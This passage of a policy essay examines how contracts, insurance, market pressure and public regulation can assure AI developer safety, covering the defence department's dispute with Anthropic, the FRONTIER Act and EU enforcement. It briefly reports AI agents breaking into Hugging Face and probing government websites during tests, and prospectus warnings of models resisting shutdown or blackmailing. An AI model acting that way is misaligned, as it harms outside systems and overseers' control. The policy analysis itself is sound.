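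Contract lawyers partly address this problem by adding a general duty to follow good professional practice. This works well in medicine, where a court can ask other surgeons what they would have done. Frontier developers have few settled practices to compare against, and they disagree about some of the most important ones. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny also accepted that contracting works better when suppliers lose customers to competitors over poor quality. But customers have to notice the poor quality first, and in the example they would notice nothing until the failure.

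### What AI buyers ask for now

The US government's main instruction on buying large language models is OMB Memorandum M-26-04, which the White House budget office issued in December 2025. It tells agencies to write into their contracts the principles that models should be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Under the executive order behind the memorandum, a vendor that loses a contract for breaking the principles also pays the cost of removing its model.

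These contract terms provide a real remedy, but they cover the model's output, not how its developer handles security or decides on releases.

The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, proposed its own AI clause in March 2026. The draft would require vendors to protect government data and report incidents, but it would also let the government use the AI for any lawful purpose, which would reduce vendors' ability to limit that use.

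A large private buyer can demand more than the federal minimum if the developer wants the sale badly enough. It could ask for an outside audit at one of the levels Brundage and colleagues describe, advance notice of model changes, and the right to run its own tests. It could also ask for a higher liability cap, which may be the hardest of these terms to get. Commercial software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees, which was too little to deter the developer in the hypothetical example.

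Local governments have tried a lighter approach through the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public-sector organisations. The coalition publishes a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for AI vendors about data, testing and intended use. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied how well the FactSheet works by interviewing nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and by having two AI governance experts review 39 completed FactSheets.

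Agencies wanted to use the FactSheets to check vendors and assess risk, but vendors often treated them as marketing or a low-risk formality. The answers often lacked the detail on design, testing and governance that an agency would need to make a decision. In its own review, the coalition mostly checked that vendors had answered every question, and left each agency to judge the quality of the answers.

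Kuehnert and colleagues still found the FactSheets useful for starting a conversation, and they recommended combining them with tests or third-party evaluation. Their sample came from a coalition whose members had chosen to take part, so vendors in general may disclose even less.

An agency could make a vendor's answers more reliable by attaching the FactSheet to the contract as a warranty, so that a false answer would be a breach. Vendors would probably respond with vaguer answers, so the agency would have to ask narrower questions, such as what the error rate is on a named test, and know enough to tell a good figure from a bad one.

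### The defence department and Anthropic

All of this assumes buyers want more safety, but in 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions on AI.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of the negotiation, which are largely undisputed. The department had used a government version of Anthropic's Claude since March 2025, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

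Anthropic objected partly because it believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept and said he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government can use to exclude a company from defence contracts. He also raised the possibility of compelling Anthropic to supply the model under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March.

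The department acted under two statutes, and the two courts that heard the cases disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no fair chance to respond, and had done more than the first statute allowed. She granted permanent relief but noted that the department remained free to choose another vendor.

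On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation and that people might die as a result. It held that this statute, unlike the one in the California case, doesn't require a bad motive by the supplier. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under both statutes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported that the majority also found that the department had reacted to the failed negotiation and not to Anthropic's speech.

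On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case. While the September ruling stands, the department can exclude Anthropic's products, and some contractors may have to report where they use them and stop using them.

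The department asked for less safety only in some respects. Before the dispute, it had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for a Top Secret facility clearance, and Claude had passed a demanding federal review of cloud security. Those checks protected the department's own secrets and systems, while the two disputed limits mainly protected other people, such as Americans under surveillance and civilians near an autonomous weapon. A buyer has much less reason to pay to prevent harm to third parties, which economists call an externality, than harm to itself.

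Opponents make a serious argument that officials accountable to voters should set the limits on war. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company embedded in military systems keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Even if this argument is right, the limits would have to come from Congress or the courts, because the department's contracts would no longer supply them.

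Competition weakened Anthropic's position. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the department had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies, but not Anthropic, on classified systems. Seventeen former officials warned in a brief that the designation could discourage other developers from setting their own safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

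The contract also provided weak assurance while it lasted. Anthropic had the department's promise to keep to its usage limits but no right to inspect compliance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had no technical means of enforcing those limits and could not directly see how the department used the model.

The military dispute shows that a powerful buyer may use a contract to remove a safety limit, and that it can often find a rival supplier willing to agree. But we can't generalize from one dispute to all buyers. A hospital that buys AI, for example, can face lawsuits from the patients it harms, so its interests are closer to theirs.

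### Insurance as a price on risk

An insurer cares about a company's safety practices because it would have to pay for some of the harm. Before it offers a policy, it questions the company in a process called underwriting. For an AI product, the questions might cover what the system can do without human approval, how the company tests it and what has gone wrong before. A company that lies in its answers risks losing its cover when it makes a claim.

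The insurer then sets a price, a maximum payout and exclusions, which are the kinds of loss it won't cover. It can also offer a discount for precautions. Suppose a firm whose AI agent makes payments has a 2% yearly chance of a $5 million claim. The insurer's expected cost is $100,000 a year. If requiring human approval of large payments halves the chance of a claim, the insurer saves an expected $50,000 a year. It could take $40,000 off the premium, and a firm that can add the approval step for $30,000 would then add it.

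Insurance helps when contracts are incomplete. A customer can usually enforce only the clauses it thought to write, but an insurer pays for a covered loss whatever caused it. The insurer therefore has a reason to look for hidden cost-cutting like that in the hospital example, and to charge more when it finds any.

Anaesthesia is the most encouraging precedent. In the early 1980s, anaesthetists in the United States made up a much larger share of malpractice payouts than of doctors. Harvard's teaching hospitals jointly owned their insurer, so they paid for their own accidents. Their anaesthetists studied the claims, found that many patients were harmed because nobody noticed in time that they had stopped breathing properly, and in 1985 adopted minimum standards for monitoring. The national society of anaesthetists adopted similar standards the next year and began studying insurers' closed claims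 across the country. Some insurers cut premiums for doctors who used the new monitors.

Eichhorn (1989), in *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring*, counted serious accidents among relatively healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals. There were 10 in about 757,000 operations before the standards and 1 in about 244,000 afterwards. At the old rate the hospitals would have expected about 3.2 accidents in the later period, and the probability of seeing one or none by luck is

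$$e^{-3.2}(1 + 3.2) \approx 0.17.$$

The figures are encouraging but far from conclusive, because monitors were also improving at the time and anaesthetists had professional reasons to adopt them. Insurance probably helped most by collecting the accident records in one place and giving the hospitals a financial reason to study them.

AI insurance has few of these advantages yet. Insurers have a short record of claims, and AI systems change before that record can grow. Many insurers have responded by excluding AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. An insurer that excludes AI losses has no money at stake in AI safety, so it has little reason to ask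 about it.

Other companies have started to sell separate cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has built its business around AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers security, safety, reliability, data protection, accountability and harm to society. An outside auditor checks the agent against the standard, and the result helps an insurer decide whether to cover the agent and at what price. The standard certifies a product, so a company that builds a customer service agent on someone else's model could pass without anyone examining the laboratory that trained the model.

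Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, dispute the wider hope that insurers will act as private safety regulators. They argue that insurers often lack both the ability and the incentive to reduce risk. An insurer that pays for research into safer methods may see its rivals copy the results. If it sets strict requirements, customers can move to a less demanding insurer. It can often protect its profits more cheaply by raising the price, lowering the maximum payout or adding an exclusion, none of which makes the customer safer.

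Their argument fits the AI exclusions well but anaesthesia less well. The Harvard insurer was unusual, though, because the hospitals that owned it kept the savings from safer care and had no reason to shop around for a more lenient policy. AI developers could set up a similar mutual insurer, and it might share incident records that companies now keep to themselves. But with only a few members, it would struggle to spread the cost of a large loss.

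Insurance gives the weakest incentive to prevent the largest losses. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $100 million accident as in a $10 billion disaster, so it has no financial reason to prefer precautions that only keep losses from growing beyond $100 million. The developer may not be able to pay the rest. Insurers of nuclear plants inspect the sites they cover, but under laws that require operators to carry insurance and specify who pays above the limit. No such law covers frontier developers in the United States.

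## The case for market pressure

Customers can leave a developer they think is careless, staff can resign, and investors can sell their shares. None of them needs a contract clause or a new law to do so. Supporters of market pressure argue that a company that fears these losses will take more care, and that a company known for safety will win business from its rivals.

### How safety information costs or earns money

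Business customers have the most direct influence. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue and that neither had a long-term contract. Anthropic could therefore lose roughly $1.1 billion in revenue at short notice.

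These customers want reliability above all, because an AI agent that deletes a database or leaks client files costs them money at once. But they also want low prices. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that on Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models (which anyone can download) went from 13% of text traffic in April to more than half in August. The same ease of switching that lets customers leave a careless developer also lets them leave a careful one for a cheaper model.

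Staff matter because they are scarce and can start a competitor. Anthropic's founders were OpenAI researchers who left over safety concerns, and the Los Angeles Times reports that their company has now surpassed OpenAI. Anthropic has roughly 5,300 employees and annual revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus. Staff also know things outsiders don't, although employers can discourage them from talking. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

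Investors decide how cheaply a company can raise money. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices would probably do better financially. Only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good. Most of these investors therefore have a financial reason to favour safer companies, but may not be able to identify them.

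A lender earns only interest even if a company thrives, so it has more reason than a shareholder to worry about disasters. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. If a bad safety record added one percentage point to the interest rate on $20 billion of debt, the borrower would pay an extra $200 million a year. Lenders have limited leverage over Anthropic for now, because the company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

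Journalists supply much of the information that the others act on. Reuters and other outlets saw Anthropic's draft prospectus about four weeks before the company published it.

### The disclosure argument

Economic theory gives a reason to expect companies to reveal their safety records without being forced. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) assume that a seller can keep quiet about quality but can't lie about it. Under that assumption, good sellers disclose, and buyers treat silence as a sign of low quality.

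Suppose three AI developers, A, B and C, each have one contract to sell. If buyers knew how safe each system was, they would pay $90 million for A's, $60 million for B's and $30 million for C's. The buyers know these three values but not which developer has which.

1. If all three firms stay silent, buyers offer each of them the average, $60 million.
2. A can get $90 million by publishing its test results, so it publishes them.
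3. Buyers now know that a silent firm must be B or C, so they offer $45 million, the average of those two. B can get $60 million by publishing, so it does.
4. Only C is still silent. Buyers work out which firm it is and offer $30 million.

The same thing happens with any number of firms. Buyers offer each silent firm the average value of the silent group. The best firm in that group is worth more than that, so it gains by disclosing.

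### What happens when buyers can't check

If nobody can check the claims, C can publish the same favorable summary as A. Buyers learn nothing from the summaries, so they offer every firm $60 million. Suppose safety work costs A $40 million and B $20 million, while C does none. The table gives each firm's profit in millions of dollars.

| Firm | Profit if buyers can check | Profit at first if they can't | Profit after A and B stop their safety work |
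|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 30 | 60 | 30 |

A and B could each earn $60 million by quietly dropping their safety work, because the price no longer depends on it. Once both do, every system is worth $30 million and buyers learn to offer no more than that. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare AI to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers discount every seller's claims because they can't tell which are true.

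The argument has other weak points even when claims can be checked. Publishing a candid report can cost a firm money by helping plaintiffs and competitors. If it cost each firm $20 million, A would still publish but B wouldn't, because publishing gains B only $15 million. Buyers then couldn't tell B from C. Buyers also have to know whether a firm has results to publish. A developer that never tested for a dangerous ability can truthfully say that it has no bad results, so it may do better in the market by not testing.

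AI developers haven't behaved as they would if the simple version of the case for market pressure were right. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that frontier developers were disclosing less and that independent tests did not always confirm what they reported. Transparency about the large models that underlie AI products fell in 2025, after improving in 2024.

### Company ratings

A published rating puts companies side by side, which can make a company's silence about its safety practices more noticeable. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes its Index twice a year with the stated aim of "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

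The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected public documents, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, using their own judgment to weight the indicators. The Institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area scores to get an overall score, on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0.

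| Company | Overall grade and score | Safety framework | Existential safety | Change since December 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | None | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Down from C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | None | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Up from D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Down from D | Yes |
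| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | None | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | Down from D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | Down from D | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | New entry | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. This seems to support Grossman and Milgrom, but not answering may have caused some of the low grades, because answering is one of the 37 indicators and the answers gave reviewers more to credit. Mistral objected that the method doesn't suit developers of open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

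The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it for its AI Safety Index. It also couldn't grade how well they protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish the details. Customers can therefore learn more from the Index about what a company has promised and disclosed than about what happens inside it.

The Index has had little visible effect on the companies so far. Of the eight that also appeared in the previous edition, one improved its overall grade, four got worse and three stayed the same. Changes to the Index, which added two indicators and a reviewer, may partly explain these results, and the companies might have done worse without the Index. Hospital report cards have a longer record, with mixed results.

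Investors have their own ratings, but these can measure things other than safety practices. Before Anthropic's share sale, PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, gave the company 8.0 for "governance optionality" and expected the final score to fall between 5.5 and 8.5. The open questions were mostly about corporate structure, such as whether the founders would keep control. A company could score well on this kind of rating without showing that its safety team can stop a release.

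### What investors did with Anthropic's warnings

Investors have an unusually good chance to ask about safety when a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO). Anthropic's filing of 26 October devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including models that might resist shutdown or blackmail people, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. US securities law requires companies to tell investors about major risks, so commercial motives explain only part of this candour. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

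Some investors saw safety as a business problem. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the immediate issue was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow. Even so, Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and increased the number on sale from 825 million to about 980 million. The shares closed 17% above the IPO price on their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

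This doesn't prove that investors ignored safety. Some may have trusted Anthropic more than its rivals, and the price might have been higher without the warnings. But the warnings didn't stop the company from raising $81.3 billion. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticized the filing for including little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares, so even an honest one would leave that gap.

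### Pulling rivals upward

Supporters also claim that one careful company can raise standards across an industry, because rivals copy whatever wins customers and staff. At Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the goal as making the industry better "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time" (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

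Safety frameworks are the best example. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards that a model's dangerous abilities would require. OpenAI published a similar document that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. By July 2026, Meta and xAI had frameworks too.

No law required the first imitations of a rival's safety framework, so competition for reputation and staff may well have encouraged them. Later imitations are weaker evidence of market pressure, because governments obtained public commitments from developers at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the Future of Life Institute noted that companies published their fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. It also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker, so a developer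 can copy a rival's framework without adopting the practices that made it useful.

### Harm that falls on other people

Even well-informed customers and investors have limited reason to pay for safety that mainly protects strangers. This externality problem is the most serious objection to relying on market pressure.

Here is a hypothetical example. A developer runs a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. It would bear $5 billion of the damage and other people would bear the rest. A precaution that costs $200 million a year would halve the chance, from 1% to 0.5%. The expected yearly saving is

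$$0.005 \times \$100\text{ billion} = \$500\text{ million} \quad \text{for society, and}$$

$$0.005 \times \$5\text{ billion} = \$25\text{ million} \quad \text{for the developer.}$$

The developer would spend $200 million to save $25 million, so it declines. Society as a whole loses $300 million a year, the amount by which the benefit exceeds the cost.

Market pressure could make the precaution pay for itself if customers who valued it brought in another $175 million of profit a year. But those customers would have to confirm that the precaution existed, and most would pay only to reduce the risk to themselves.

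It would also pay if the developer expected to bear at least $40 billion of the damage. A fall in its share price could cause a loss that large. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, so a drop of less than 4% would cost shareholders $40 billion. A large listed company may therefore have far more to lose than the $5 billion in the example.

Market pressure helps less with the worst disasters, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. A $10 trillion disaster would cost them no more than a smaller one that wiped out the company. In the extreme case, thezvi points out, Anthropic's stock and bond would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Insurance may not cover the remaining losses either. Anthropic warned that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns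 of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

### Competition and restraint in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of the companies made their pledges depend on what competitors did.

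Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Yeni Safak reported. According to the prospectus, more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. It also had $69.8 billion of purchases and leases falling due within 12 months, and must make many of its payments for computing however little capacity it uses. During a long pause, its sales would shrink but it would still owe most of that money.

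Yet developers did stop some work later in the year. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems, wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI also held back a new model that month that had done badly in safety tests.

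These decisions had a commercial motive, since a bank is unlikely to buy a model that breaks into other companies' computers. But developers also had legal reasons to be careful. Wrongful-death suits against AI companies had multiplied, and advocacy groups have sued Anthropic and other developers for allegedly building models they knew could cause catastrophic harm. Some of the people making the decisions may have thought that continuing was dangerous. The public record doesn't show which motive mattered most.

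OpenAI's postponed share listing has the same ambiguity. The Los Angeles Times linked the delay to mounting safety risks, while Yeni Safak reported that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, on national security grounds. NDTV, which described the order as a ban on releasing the related Mythos model to foreigners, reported that the government lifted it on 30 June. The delay was clearly political and Anthropic had no choice about it, so it isn't evidence that markets reward caution.

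The voluntary pauses are modest evidence for market pressure. They show that a developer will give up some progress when a failure is public or a product isn't fit to sell. But they came after something had gone wrong. The abandoned pledge was a promise to stop before a disaster and stay stopped while competitors carried on, and in that case competition pushed towards less caution.

Amodei seems to accept this. In an essay on 12 September, he urged the whole industry to slow down and argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone. The Future of Life Institute found that earlier calls by Anthropic and others for a pause were also conditional on competitors in several countries stopping at the same time.

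On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its models and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects four of its seven directors. This structure makes the promise more believable because shareholders who want faster releases can't outvote the founders, but it also prevents shareholders from forcing the company to be more cautious.

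## The case for a public regulator behind private assurance

Customers, shareholders and insurers can stop dealing with a developer, but none of them can make it open its records or stop a training run. An accreditor can't either, because it can enter a developer's offices only with permission. Some scholars and legislators therefore argue that private assurance works only if a public body has the legal power to compel access and punish refusal.

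Supporters of a public regulator would keep the private arrangements, which already depend on the state. Medicare made accreditation valuable to hospitals, courts enforce contracts, and securities law required Anthropic to tell investors about major risks.

### Persuasion first, penalties in reserve

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, rejected the choice between trusting companies and punishing them. If a regulator punishes every fault, willing companies start to hide their problems and fight in court. If it only ever persuades, companies that never meant to comply take advantage of it. They proposed an "enforcement pyramid", in which the regulator starts with the mildest step and moves up only when the company doesn't respond:

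1. persuasion
2. a formal warning
3. a civil fine
4. criminal prosecution
5. suspension of the company's licence
6. permanent loss of the licence

Most cases should end with persuasion, because the company knows what comes next. The regulator also moves back down when the company cooperates.

A hypothetical example shows why the middle steps matter. An AI developer needs to spend $40 million to fix a security weakness. The regulator's only penalty is a shutdown that would cost the developer $10 billion, which is so drastic that the developer puts the chance of it at 1 in 1,000. The expected cost of refusing is

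$$0.001 \times \$10\text{ billion} = \$10\text{ million},$$

so the developer refuses. Now give the regulator a $100 million fine as well, and suppose the developer thinks there is a 60% chance of having to pay it. Refusing now costs at least $60 million on average, and the developer makes the repair. The fine is a hundredth of the size of the shutdown, but it works better because the regulator would actually use it.

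Ayres and Braithwaite also described "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own safety rules, a regulator approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence. The Illinois audit law resembles this, except that the state doesn't approve a developer's framework before it takes effect.

Healy and Braithwaite (2006) applied the pyramid to hospitals in *Designing Safer Health Care through Responsive Regulation*. Voluntary improvement and professional self-regulation are near the base, outside checks on a hospital's own safety systems are higher up, and government command is at the top. The case for starting near the base is strong in medicine, because managers learn about many errors only from the people who made them, and a nurse who expects punishment for reporting a drug error may keep quiet. The same applies to near-misses at AI developers.

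But the pyramid works best when the regulator deals with a company many times and can safely wait for a response. It suits a developer with sloppy records better than one about to release a dangerous model. In the second case, the regulator might have to start near the top.

### The chemical industry's test

The best-known test of private promises backed by neither a regulator nor an outside assessor comes from the chemical industry. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US industry's trade association later adopted Responsible Care, a programme started by Canadian producers, and required its members to take part. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution prevention, process safety and emergency response. At first they assessed their own progress, with no compulsory outside check and no real prospect of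 expulsion for poor performance.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release, and compared that with what it actually released. A plant expected to release 100 units that released 130 was dirtier than its peers. They tested whether the gap between actual and expected releases narrowed faster at members' plants.

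Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, improved more slowly than non-members, and companies with worse records had been more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that companies could use membership to share in the programme's good name without doing the work. A careless AI developer can similarly copy a rival's safety framework. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

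*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found the opposite for accidents. It estimated that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by roughly 70%, again before outside certification became compulsory. One plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, self-regulation can work where the company bears much of the harm, and a regulator matters most where it falls mostly on others.

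In the 2000s the association began requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. The effect of this change on Responsible Care is less certain, because all members faced the same requirement, which left no lasting group of uncertified members for comparison, and emissions were falling across the industry anyway.

The closest evidence comes from ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that members could combine with Responsible Care to meet the new requirement. It relies on outside auditors but doesn't require companies to publish the audits. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities and found that certified ones reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones, after allowing for their earlier records. So outside checks may help even when no public body punishes a bad result.

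The history of Responsible Care is therefore stronger evidence for outside scrutiny than for a public regulator. But researchers could show that the programme had failed only because Congress had required all large plants, members or not, to report their emissions, and nobody has comparable figures for AI developers.

### Public powers over AI developers

Four public powers are in use or under discussion. The FRONTIER Act in the second row is still a bill, and the table describes the version its sponsors introduced in July 2026.

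| Power | Can it compel evidence? | Can it halt a release? | Penalties afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, including access to the model | Yes, within the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, directly and through licensed assessors | Yes, and it could also halt training and internal use | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
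| Federal Trade Commission | Yes, including sworn testimony | Only through a settlement or legal proceedings | Civil penalties in some cases |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Yes, through subpoenas and the court | Only if a judge orders it | $2,500 per violation, and surrender of profits |

#### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through the model's source code if necessary. It can also order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For a company with €30 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €900 million.

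Under the AI Act, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with a company before ordering a measure. If the company offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

Most developers use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. For the most capable models, the code's safety chapter calls for independent external evaluators as well as the company's own tests. A company can skip the external evaluators if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.

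The code mostly calls for outsiders to test models, which doesn't accredit the company. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. That is a serious gap, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July included experimental models still being tested.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The American bill would cover that gap. It applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), covered developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization".

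This assessor would judge whether the company followed its framework and, unlike the Illinois audit, whether the framework was good enough. The bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the assessor access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The assessor would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time so the company couldn't ask for changes before officials saw it. The company would then have 14 days to describe its repairs, and the assessor would have another seven to judge whether they were adequate. Officials could see the unredacted report and the evidence behind it, and order an extra assessment at any time.

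An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. This power would apply to any frontier developer, regardless of revenue, so it could apply even to a company like Safe Superintelligence.

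The bill is weakest in the middle of the pyramid. The government could fine a company for blocking its assessor or failing to respond to a report, but officials would have no clear power to order a specific fix before a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the independent verification model and supports the bill, asked Congress to let the government push companies to close gaps earlier.

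The bill is also far from becoming law. The House sent it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Rep. Jay Obernolte, its Republican co-author, had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Instead, Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the bill, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, but the bill will have to start again if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

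The two versions differ most on state law. The original would stop states from setting their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which threatens the Illinois law. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released the full text by the end of November.

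#### The Federal Trade Commission

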